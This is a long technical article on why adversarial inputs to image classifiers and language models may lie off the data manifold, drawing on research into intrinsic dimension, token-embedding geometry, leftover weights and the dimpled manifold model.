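# Off-manifold adversarial inputs: why optimised prompts that work can fall outside a model's training distribution

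## What is a data manifold, and when is an input off it?

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a machine-learning model produce an output its designers did not intend. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which make an image classifier name the wrong object. Adversarial inputs to language models include strings of odd-looking text, found by computer search, that steer the model towards an output the searcher picked beforehand. Many adversarial inputs look unlike anything in the model's training data. A common explanation for why they work is that real data fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold, and training does little to determine what the model does elsewhere. Inputs outside this region are called off-manifold.

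### Photographs as points in a space

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If each number can take 256 values, the space contains about 10^7,398 different images, and almost all of them look like random noise.

Photographs are extremely rare in such a space. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate the probability of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, after shrinking them to 64 by 64 grey pixels. They estimated that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images are such photographs, so someone who set the pixels at random would hit one about once in 10^4,680 tries.

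Photographs are rare in the space of possible images, but they also have neighbours there, since brightening or bending a photograph slightly produces another photograph. Without such neighbours, photographs could be isolated points that form no surface. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, pair these two properties, which they call sparsity and smoothness. Together they suggest a manifold, a smooth shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. In its simplest form, the manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data often lie on an unknown manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

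The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates an input has, here 3,072. The intrinsic dimension is the smaller number of independent ways the data vary. Photographs of one chair on a turntable have an ambient dimension of 3,072 and an intrinsic dimension of one, because the turntable's angle determines every coordinate.

Real collections vary in more ways than a chair on a turntable, but still in far fewer than 3,072. A simple way to check is principal component analysis, which ranks straight directions by how much a dataset varies along them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs. The first 98 components account for 90% of the variance, and the first 216 account for 95%. The photographs therefore lie near a flat sheet of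 98 dimensions, but not exactly in it, because the other 2,974 directions account for the remaining 10% of the variance.

A flat sheet also fits a curved surface poorly. The turntable photographs form a one-dimensional loop, but a flat sheet may need dozens of dimensions to contain it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a method that allows for curves. It infers the dimension from how the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours grow. The estimates were between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours were used, and between 26 and 43 for full-size ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 numbers each. As a check, the paper applied the method to artificial pictures that a generator had made from ten free numbers, and the estimates settled around ten.

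These figures are probably too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work showing that the nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates dimension, and reports values from a newer method for MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits: 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Pope and colleagues had estimated between 7 and 13 for the whole set. These estimates differ too much to rely on any particular number, but even 152 is well below the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which is enough to support the qualitative claim.

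### Directions along the data and away from it

At any point on a manifold, tangent directions run along it and normal directions leave it at right angles. Turning the chair by one degree moves the image in a tangent direction, while adding a faint speckle that no turn could produce moves it in a normal direction.

Normal directions far outnumber tangent ones. If we use the 98-dimensional sheet as a model of the CIFAR-10 manifold, each point has 98 tangent directions and 2,974 normal ones. A step in a random direction therefore nearly always leaves the sheet, with only about 3% of its squared length along the sheet on average.

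An input's distance from the manifold is its distance to the nearest point on it. If the manifold is curved, an input can have more than one nearest point, as the centre of a circle is equally close to every point on the circle. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) uses a quantity called reach, the largest distance within which every point has exactly one nearest point on the manifold. A tightly curved or folded manifold has a small reach. An input farther away than the reach may have several nearest photographs, and therefore several directions that lead straight away from the data.

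Attacks on neural networks mostly work with gradients. Suppose a network computes a score f(x) for the label "cat" from an image x. The gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇f(x), is a list of 3,072 numbers that gives how fast the score rises as each coordinate rises. For a small change δ to the image,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

so among all steps of the same small length, a step along the gradient raises the score most. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights while the data stay fixed.) Wherever the manifold has tangent directions, the input gradient splits into two parts:

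∇f(x) = tangent part + normal part.

The tangent part of the gradient describes how the score responds as one plausible picture turns into another, and the normal part describes how it responds to changes that never occur in real data. In the image examples in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), only the tangent part has visible structure. An attacker who simply follows the gradient moves the input along both parts.

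### Three meanings of "off"

People who call an input off-manifold may mean that it lies off a surface, lies outside the support of a distribution, or has low probability. Writers conflate these three properties because they often occur together, but each can hold without the others.

Whether an input lies off a surface depends on its distance from that surface. An input is either inside or outside the support of a distribution, which is roughly the smallest region that contains all of the distribution's probability (formally, the smallest closed set with probability one). An input's probability is a matter of degree and depends on how often the input occurs.

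An input can be on the surface but outside the support. For example, the flat sheet through CIFAR-10 has no edge, so a point far enough along one of its 98 directions is still exactly on the sheet, even though its pixel values are outside the range that any screen can show.

An input can also be inside the support but far from the manifold. Adding a tiny amount of random Gaussian noise to every photograph in a collection expands the support to the entire space, because a Gaussian's density is never zero. A square of static is then inside the support, but it is as far from the surface of clean photographs as before. This difference matters in practice because many image generators learn the gradient of the data's log-probability, and *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) explains that this gradient is undefined for data confined to a low-dimensional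 manifold. The strict version of the manifold hypothesis, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) states as all of the probability lying on the manifold, also requires a new notion of density, because a thin surface has no volume in the ordinary sense.

Low probability is the least reliable of the three, because real photographs vary so much in probability. Across 50,000 ImageNet test images, Guth and colleagues found probability densities that differ by a factor of about 10^14,000. Pictures of small objects on a blank background have the highest densities, and pictures full of texture have the lowest. Textured pictures still appear in the dataset because there are so many more possible images of that kind. A plain grey square had a higher density than any of the example photographs Guth and colleagues display, so high density doesn't make an image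 a photograph either.

Their results also count against the picture of the manifold as one clean sheet. Plausible variations span few dimensions around a simple image but nearly all 4,096 around a densely textured one, even at fairly large scales, so hardly any direction from the textured image leads off the manifold. Guth and colleagues conclude that the findings "challenge simple interpretations of the manifold hypothesis". Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list looser versions, in which the support's dimension varies from place to place, the support has sharp points or crossings, or the data gather near a manifold without lying on it. For images, then, the thin region exists but its dimension varies, and "off the manifold" describes noise around a chair on a white background better than noise around a gravel path.

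### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector learned in training (768 numbers in GPT-2), and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations. The model uses the last of them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

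"Manifold" means something different at each of these stages.

For the text itself, the manifold is only an analogy. The possible inputs are separate strings, about 10^94 of them at a length of twenty GPT-2 tokens, with nothing between them. A person can darken a photograph by half a per cent but cannot move half a per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Without continuous movement, there are no tangent or normal directions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues exclude such discrete data from their definition and treat it separately.

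The exact notion for text is probability under the data on which the model trained. The probability of a string is a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a language model estimates them, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is calculated from that estimate. A string is off-distribution if its probability is very low compared with that of ordinary text of similar length. The comparison is needed because any particular fifty-token sentence, even an ordinary one, is very improbable. The support of the model's estimate doesn't identify off-distribution strings, because the formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so the support includes every string.

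Embeddings, by contrast, are points in a continuous space, so distances between them are meaningful. The vocabulary forms a cloud of tens of thousands of points, which may or may not lie along a smooth surface. Gradients can also be computed in this space, but following them usually leads to points between the token embeddings that match no token. A researcher with access to the model's internals can still use those points as input vectors, and a sequence of such freely chosen vectors is called a soft prompt.

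Activations also lie in a continuous space, and at each layer ordinary text may reach only a small part of it. This matters mainly to researchers who edit activations directly.

### A statistical test on token embeddings

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) directly tested whether the embedding cloud follows a smooth surface. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test can reject, was that the neighbourhood of each token is smooth and not too sharply curved.

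The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. If the tokens lie evenly along a line, doubling r doubles the count. On a sheet it quadruples the count, and on a smooth surface of dimension d the count grows as r^d. Plotting the count against r on logarithmic scales then gives a straight line with slope d. In GPT-2, for example, the line for the token "#" has a slope of about 53. If the slope changes significantly at some radius, the dimension there is not constant, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the tokens form a manifold around the given token.

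Robinson and colleagues also tested a less restrictive structure, a fibre bundle. An example is a long thin strip, which looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise, so a significant rise rejects this structure too. They used a p-value threshold of 0.001 throughout.

They ran the tests on four open models.

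| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Smallest p-value | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The counts are small, about one token in a thousand, which is roughly how many a threshold of 0.001 would flag by chance with no correction. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values account for multiple testing. Even if each is multiplied by the size of the vocabulary, which is a harsh correction, it is still at or below about 0.01. One sound rejection rules out a smooth surface for the whole cloud, within the limits on curvature that the test assumes.

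The spread of local dimensions is at least as strong as evidence against a single connected manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, at close range, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter 531 or more. Using a different measure, Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found that intrinsic dimension varies across tokens, and that low-dimensional tokens often belong to clusters with a coherent meaning.

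The test has limits, most of which Robinson and colleagues state. A rejection does not show what shape the cloud has instead, and a token can pass without having been shown to lie on a manifold. The team also had to estimate the reach by looking at graphs for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, a manifold could still fit, but it would have to be sharply curved. They predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, and they give a theorem on when irregularities carry through to the output, but they leave testing actual answers to future work.

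The test rejects the assumption that all tokens lie on one smooth surface, and with it any single figure for that surface's dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still posits a smooth, connected manifold for every layer, with the token embeddings on the first. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites the test and assumes only that each small neighbourhood of related meanings lies near one or a few smooth surfaces, which is enough to speak of tangent and normal directions locally. The token embeddings do have structure, since *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimates a far lower dimension for one model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens than for random vectors in the same space.

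The test does not concern images, and it has less bearing on odd text prompts than the paper's title might suggest. When a search builds a prompt from vocabulary tokens, every vector it feeds the model is already a point in the cloud, whatever the cloud's shape. If the prompt is strange, that is because its sequence of tokens is improbable. The result applies more to soft prompts, whose vectors can lie between tokens. One can still measure how far each vector is from its nearest token, but there may be no smooth surface nearby against which to call it off-manifold.

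## Why can a small step off the manifold change a network's answer?

If the training data never vary in some direction, the weights for that direction don't affect the training error, so training leaves them at their random starting values. These weights do no harm on inputs like the training data, but they affect the output as soon as an input moves in that direction.

The arithmetic is simplest in a linear model, f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of weights. For a training input x, the gradient of the error with respect to w is a number times x, so each training step adds a multiple of x to w. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, its weight never changes. More generally, training doesn't change the part of w at right angles to all the training inputs. The same is true of each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network, because it starts by computing the dot product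 of its weights and the input.

### A linear example

Suppose a model has 10,001 input coordinates. The first is informative, and training has given it a weight of 2. The other 10,000 are zero in all the training data and keep their random starting weights, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's answer is the sign of its output. At a data point whose first coordinate is 1, the output is 2.

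Changing the answer by moving along the data takes a step of length 1, which lowers the first coordinate from 1 to 0. The unused weights form a vector of length about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. A step off the data, directly against this vector, lowers the output by about 10 times the step's length, so a step of length 0.2 is enough to change the answer. Spread over 10,000 coordinates, this step changes each one by roughly 0.002.

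Each unused weight has only a small effect on the output, but the step moves every coordinate in whichever direction lowers the output, so the 10,000 small effects add up. In a random step of the same length, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 0.02. A model can therefore be stable under random noise and still fail under a much smaller change chosen using its gradient.

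Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, removes the effect by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Training on the data restores only the informative weight. If the shrinkage is 0.1% per step, 5,000 steps reduce the unused weights to 0.7% of their starting size. A step off the data then has to be about 30 long to change the answer, so the shortest step that changes it is along the data.

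In this example, the inputs with output zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface that separates the two answers. Without the unused weights, the boundary would cross the line of data at a right angle, 1 unit from the data point. The unused weights tilt the boundary by about 79 degrees. It still crosses the line of data at the same place, so the answer for every data point is unchanged, but it now passes within 0.2 of the point.

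*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) analyses such tilts for linear classifiers in general. If the data have no variance in some direction, tilting the boundary along it multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no classification changes. If the variance is small, few classifications change. In one example, the variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

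Their tilts have a different cause from the one in the example. They used support vector machines, linear classifiers that training builds entirely from the training images, so no random starting weights remain. With too little regularisation, these classifiers overfitted by relying on directions in which the data barely vary, and the boundary tilted towards the data. With very strong regularisation, they approached the classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. A boundary can therefore lie close to the data either because training ignored a direction or because it relied too heavily on one.

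### A theorem for ReLU networks

Melamed and colleagues proved that the leftover-weight effect also occurs in networks with one hidden layer. Their network computes

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + u_m σ(w_m · x),

where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function. Each of the m hidden neurons passes on its product w_i · x if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The sign of N(x) is the answer.

The theorem assumes that the training data lie exactly on a flat subspace. The input space has d dimensions and the subspace has d − ℓ, so ℓ directions lead off it. The weights in each w_i start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Gradient descent trains only the w_i, while each output weight u_i stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The theorem allows any number of training examples and any labels.

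Take any point x₀ on the subspace, and let k be the number of neurons that are active there, meaning that their products are not negative. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights,

‖off-subspace part of ∇N(x₀)‖ ≥ √(kℓ / (2md)).

Here ∇N(x₀) is the input gradient, and the double bars denote length. The bound depends on k/m, the fraction of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d, the fraction of directions that lead off the data.

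The formula comes from the leftover weights. Each off-subspace coordinate of the gradient is a sum of k of them, each multiplied by 1/√m or −1/√m. This sum has variance k/(md), so the squared length over all ℓ coordinates averages kℓ/(md). The theorem guarantees at least half of this average, which allows for random variation.

To get a sense of scale, we can pretend that the CIFAR-10 photographs lie exactly in the 98-dimensional sheet near them. Then d is 3,072 and ℓ is 2,974. If half the neurons are active, the off-subspace gradient has a length of at least 0.49. At a point with output 2, following that slope in a straight line would bring the output to zero within about 4 units. By comparison, an input whose 3,072 coordinates are each of about size one has a length of about 55.

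But the slope may not stay the same, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation z that provably changes the sign of the output, with length

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to the current answer. The direction of z is the same for every point on the subspace, apart from a reversal between the two classes.

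This guarantee covers only narrow networks, since it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With the CIFAR-10 figures, that allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this width condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also loose. For an output of 2, with a quarter of the neurons counting towards k′, the bound on the length of z is about 92, more than the length of the image. The theorem matters because, as d grows, the length of a typical input grows as √d, while the bound on z grows only with the output, as long as both shares stay constant.

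The same reasoning gives two remedies. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so smaller starting weights lower this bound. L2 regularisation with strength λ and step size η multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ) at each training step, so T steps multiply the bound by (1 − ηλ)^T. To test the first remedy, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the decision boundary in directions off the subspace and had almost no effect on the distance along it.

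This work leaves curved manifolds as an open problem. On a curved surface, a direction that leads away from the data at one photograph can run along the data at another, so there may be few directions in which the network has had no training.

### Would longer training remove the effect?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect Melamed and colleagues describe disappears if training converges. They rely on an earlier theorem that once a network of this kind classifies all its training data correctly, further training makes its weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a combination of the training inputs, which has no part at right angles to the data. The part of the weights at right angles to the data does not shrink, but it becomes negligible relative to the rest.

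In the linear example, the informative weight would then keep growing while the combined length of the unused weights stayed at 10. When the informative weight reaches 10, the output at the data point is also 10, and a step off the data has to be as long as a step along it to change the answer.

This growth is slow. With the usual logistic loss, a step size of one and a single training point at 1, each step adds 1/(1 + e^w) to the informative weight w. Starting from zero, the weight passes 2 after eight steps and 10 after about 22,000. It would need about 10^43 steps to reach 100. The objection is correct in the limit, but a finite training run can stop far short of that limit.

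The later paper *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason why training does not converge in practice. It treats high-variance directions in the data as on-manifold and low-variance directions as off-manifold. Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and the step must be small enough for the steepest of them, which is a high-variance one. Progress in low-variance directions is therefore slow, a problem known as ill-conditioning.

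Haldar and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of training steps needed to learn off-manifold weights grows with the ratio of the data's variance on the manifold to its variance off it. If the data's standard deviation is 100 times smaller in one direction than in another, learning the weight for that direction takes on the order of 10,000 times as many steps.

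The slow directions matter when the fast ones cannot separate the classes completely. Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it separates those remaining cases. A model soon reaches a low error from wing length alone, while the weight for beaks is still far from its best value. Haldar and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence".

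They tested the idea by training image classifiers for far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, training error was close to zero after about ten passes through the data, but resistance to attack kept improving over 1,000 passes. It improved faster with a second-order method, which adjusts the step size to the curvature in each direction. On MNIST, the resulting networks classified about 80% of digits correctly under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study had reported 3.5% for ordinary training under the same limit.

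These gains may be partly an artefact of the test. Haldar and colleagues attacked the networks only with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient of the error while keeping the change to the image within a limit. When a network is extremely confident, that gradient is close to zero, which can stall the attack even if adversarial images lie nearby. Attacks that do not use the gradient would show how much of the improvement is real. Networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, did not improve.

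### Do more pixels make a network easier to fool?

If unused directions cause the vulnerability, adding more of them should make it worse. The 2024 paper on the dimension gap contains a theorem to this effect, which holds even after convergence. The theorem assumes that the data form several clusters, each with a random offset that extends into every dimension of the input space. These offsets carry some information about the label, so the extra directions are not strictly unused, and training gives them weights that do not fade. As the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the largest change an attack must make to any one coordinate falls towards zero, while the total length of the change levels off.

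Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information. The wider the border, the smaller the change needed to fool the network. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 to 320 pixels a side. The networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose, although one estimate of the photographs' intrinsic dimension stayed between 29 and 31.

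Tanay and Griffin found that higher dimension alone did not make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear support vector machine at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a step of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The step grew roughly in proportion to the images' width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same and was no harder to see. This result counts against the idea that dimension alone causes the problem. It does not count against the leftover-weight mechanism, because a support vector machine has no leftover starting weights, and the noise they added to every pixel gave every direction some variance.

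The largest test so far is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each on a single resolution, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. This change got smaller as the resolution rose. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on adversarial versions of the seed photographs, it fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

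Whether this makes the larger images easier to attack depends on how we measure the change. They contain 39 times as many numbers, so the total length of the change grew by a factor of about 2.6. The length of the images themselves grew by a factor of about 6, so the change became smaller relative to the images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked an older explanation that adversarial examples are unavoidable in any high-dimensional space. The proofs behind it assume that each class of images is spread smoothly over the space. The researchers' estimates suggest that each class fills a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added. With realistic numbers, the proofs no longer guarantee that adversarial examples are unavoidable. The researchers leave open whether the trend they measured comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

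### The dimpled manifold model

The theorem about leftover weights describes directions that training does not use. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training actively uses the directions off the manifold.

In the dimpled manifold model, we can picture the photographs as a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with patches of cats and patches of dogs. The decision boundary is a second sheet lying almost on top of the first. It dips just below the cats and rises just above the dogs, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the patches.

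Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the whole image manifold, because corrections for misclassified images on either side mostly push it inwards. Shamir and colleagues call this clinging. The boundary then more slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep gradients at right angles to the manifold make this easier, because they allow a shallow dimple to produce a confident answer.

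In this model, an adversarial change is small and looks like noise because it crosses the nearby boundary by moving off the manifold, rather than along it towards the other class. The change therefore need not contain anything that resembles that class. Plots of the boundary during training show both phases in small artificial examples, where the data lie on a line in the plane or a sheet in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Shamir and colleagues could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. It dropped quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, though it was already small at the start.

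They also compared attacks along and off the manifold. To approximate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Varying those numbers slightly gives a set of on-manifold directions. They then ran the same attack with every step confined either to these directions or to those perpendicular to them. The table gives the average length of the change relative to an unconstrained attack. Its last column gives the calculated length of the on-manifold change, assuming the network's gradient had no particular orientation towards the manifold.

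| Images | On-manifold dimensions / all dimensions | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | On-manifold attack if the gradient were randomly oriented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold needed changes about four to six times as long as unrestricted attacks did, while confining an attack to off-manifold directions added almost no length. This fits the dimpled manifold model, but a randomly oriented gradient would produce roughly the same result, because nearly all directions lead off the manifold. The gradient pointed away from the manifold more than chance would predict only for CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore supports the claim that short off-manifold steps are enough to change a network's answer, but gives little support to the claim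 that training turns the gradients away from the data.

The approximation of the manifold is also coarse. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs were 7.9 units from the originals on average, while the adversarial changes were about 0.3 units long. The surface that defines the on-manifold directions is therefore much farther from the original photograph than the adversarial image is.

### Perceptual manifolds

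If every photograph has misclassified images close to it, the region a network labels "cat" must extend far beyond photographs of cats. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure this region in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with probability above 0.9. Despite the name, this set need not be a thin surface.

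The sampling procedure starts from an image of random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each step changes the image along the gradient that raises the probability of the class, then clips pixel values to the permitted range. The procedure stops when the probability passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The first is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the collection along its principal components, the participation ratio is

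(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and the full number of dimensions if the variance is the same in every direction. The second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the perceptual manifolds have a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues compare this with a dimension of about 20 for natural photographs of one class, but that figure comes from the nearest-neighbour method. When both are measured the same way, the manifolds have a participation ratio of 3,060 against 10 for the photographs, and a nearest-neighbour dimension of at least 500 against 20. For an ImageNet classifier, the participation ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs.

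Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large region must pass close to every image. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension s in a space of n dimensions, with a random position. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − s)/6 + max(0, √(s/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the n − s directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With n = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

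A squared distance of 50 is still too far for the attacks the model is meant to explain. The standard CIFAR-10 test lets an attacker change each value by at most 8/255, which limits the squared length of the change to about 3. The formula also shows that distance depends on the radius as well as the dimension. For example, a tiny ball has full dimension but is still far from almost every point.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of resistance to attack. The more resistant networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and these were farther from random images. Distances measured from photographs were slightly shorter than those measured from random images, but closely tracked them. The most resistant networks had a participation ratio of around 250, still far above that of photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with participation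 ratios between 80 and 140, the samples looked like horses, dogs and deer. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

The sampling method probably accounts for part of the link between dimension and distance. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the final images are almost the same as the initial noise and have a similar dimension. A larger change may leave less of the noise intact. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore reflect little more than short steps.

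The comparison is also uneven, because the network's set contains every image it labels with confidence, while the human set contains only natural photographs. Faint random noise spreads photographs into all 3,072 dimensions, but people can still recognise a cat under it, so the set of images that people would confidently call cats is full-dimensional too.

The participation ratio would barely reflect this, because it gives little weight to directions with small variance. If evenly spread noise made up a tenth of the total variance, the ratio for photographs would rise only from 10 to about 12. Salvatore and colleagues therefore found a real difference in how the variance is distributed, but their result does not show that one set has 3,060 dimensions and the other 20. It also does not establish their conclusion that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, which would require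 comparing the volumes of two full-dimensional sets. The better evidence for a large mismatch is that an ordinary network confidently labels countless images as cats when they look like static to people.

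## Are adversarial images in fact off the manifold?

The untrained-direction argument and the dimpled manifold model both predict that adversarial images lie off the manifold. Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is, so the clearest evidence comes from artificial images, for which researchers can define the manifold themselves.

### Attacks on artificial images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Each image has 784 pixels, but six numbers determine it once the letter and font are fixed. They attacked a classifier with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they searched over the six numbers for the closest image of the same letter in the same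 font.

The closest image on the manifold to the adversarial image was almost always the original. The adversarial image was therefore about as far from the manifold as it was from the original, which means that the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result was the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, with the manifold approximated by a flat sheet through the original image and 50 of its neighbours.

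Stutz and colleagues attribute the right angle to training, which they say makes the error almost constant along the manifold. The gradient then has almost no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows it moves straight off. But, as in Shamir and colleagues' experiment, a randomly oriented gradient would give nearly the same result. Stutz and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that training is the reason.

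Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested whether attacks need to leave the manifold to succeed. They generated drawings of curves from a small set of numbers and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself. It classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. A pixel attack that was very hard to see reduced this to 12.86%. They then attacked those numbers rather than the pixels, so that every altered image was still a drawing of a curve, and recomputed the correct answer each time. Accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also found ambiguous.

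The two attacks are hard to match in size, because one changes pixels and the other changes the curve. However, Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of the curve attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and larger changes often made the curves easier to classify. They also trained networks on drawings with random noise added, so that the training data included points around the manifold. This made the pixel attack about 90% less effective, as we would expect if the attack had worked by moving images into regions missing from the original training data.

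### Errors on the manifold

A network can also make errors on the manifold. To look for them in real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a generator for each class, a network that turns ten numbers into an image of that class. Their attack changed only these numbers. Using one generator per class was meant to preserve the correct label. With a shared generator, the attack could gradually turn a handwritten 5 into a 6, and a network that called it a 6 would be right. On-manifold errors were harder to find than ordinary adversarial images, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

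Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes on new data that a test set measures. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was clear for the artificial letters and EMNIST, but weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generated images were less realistic.

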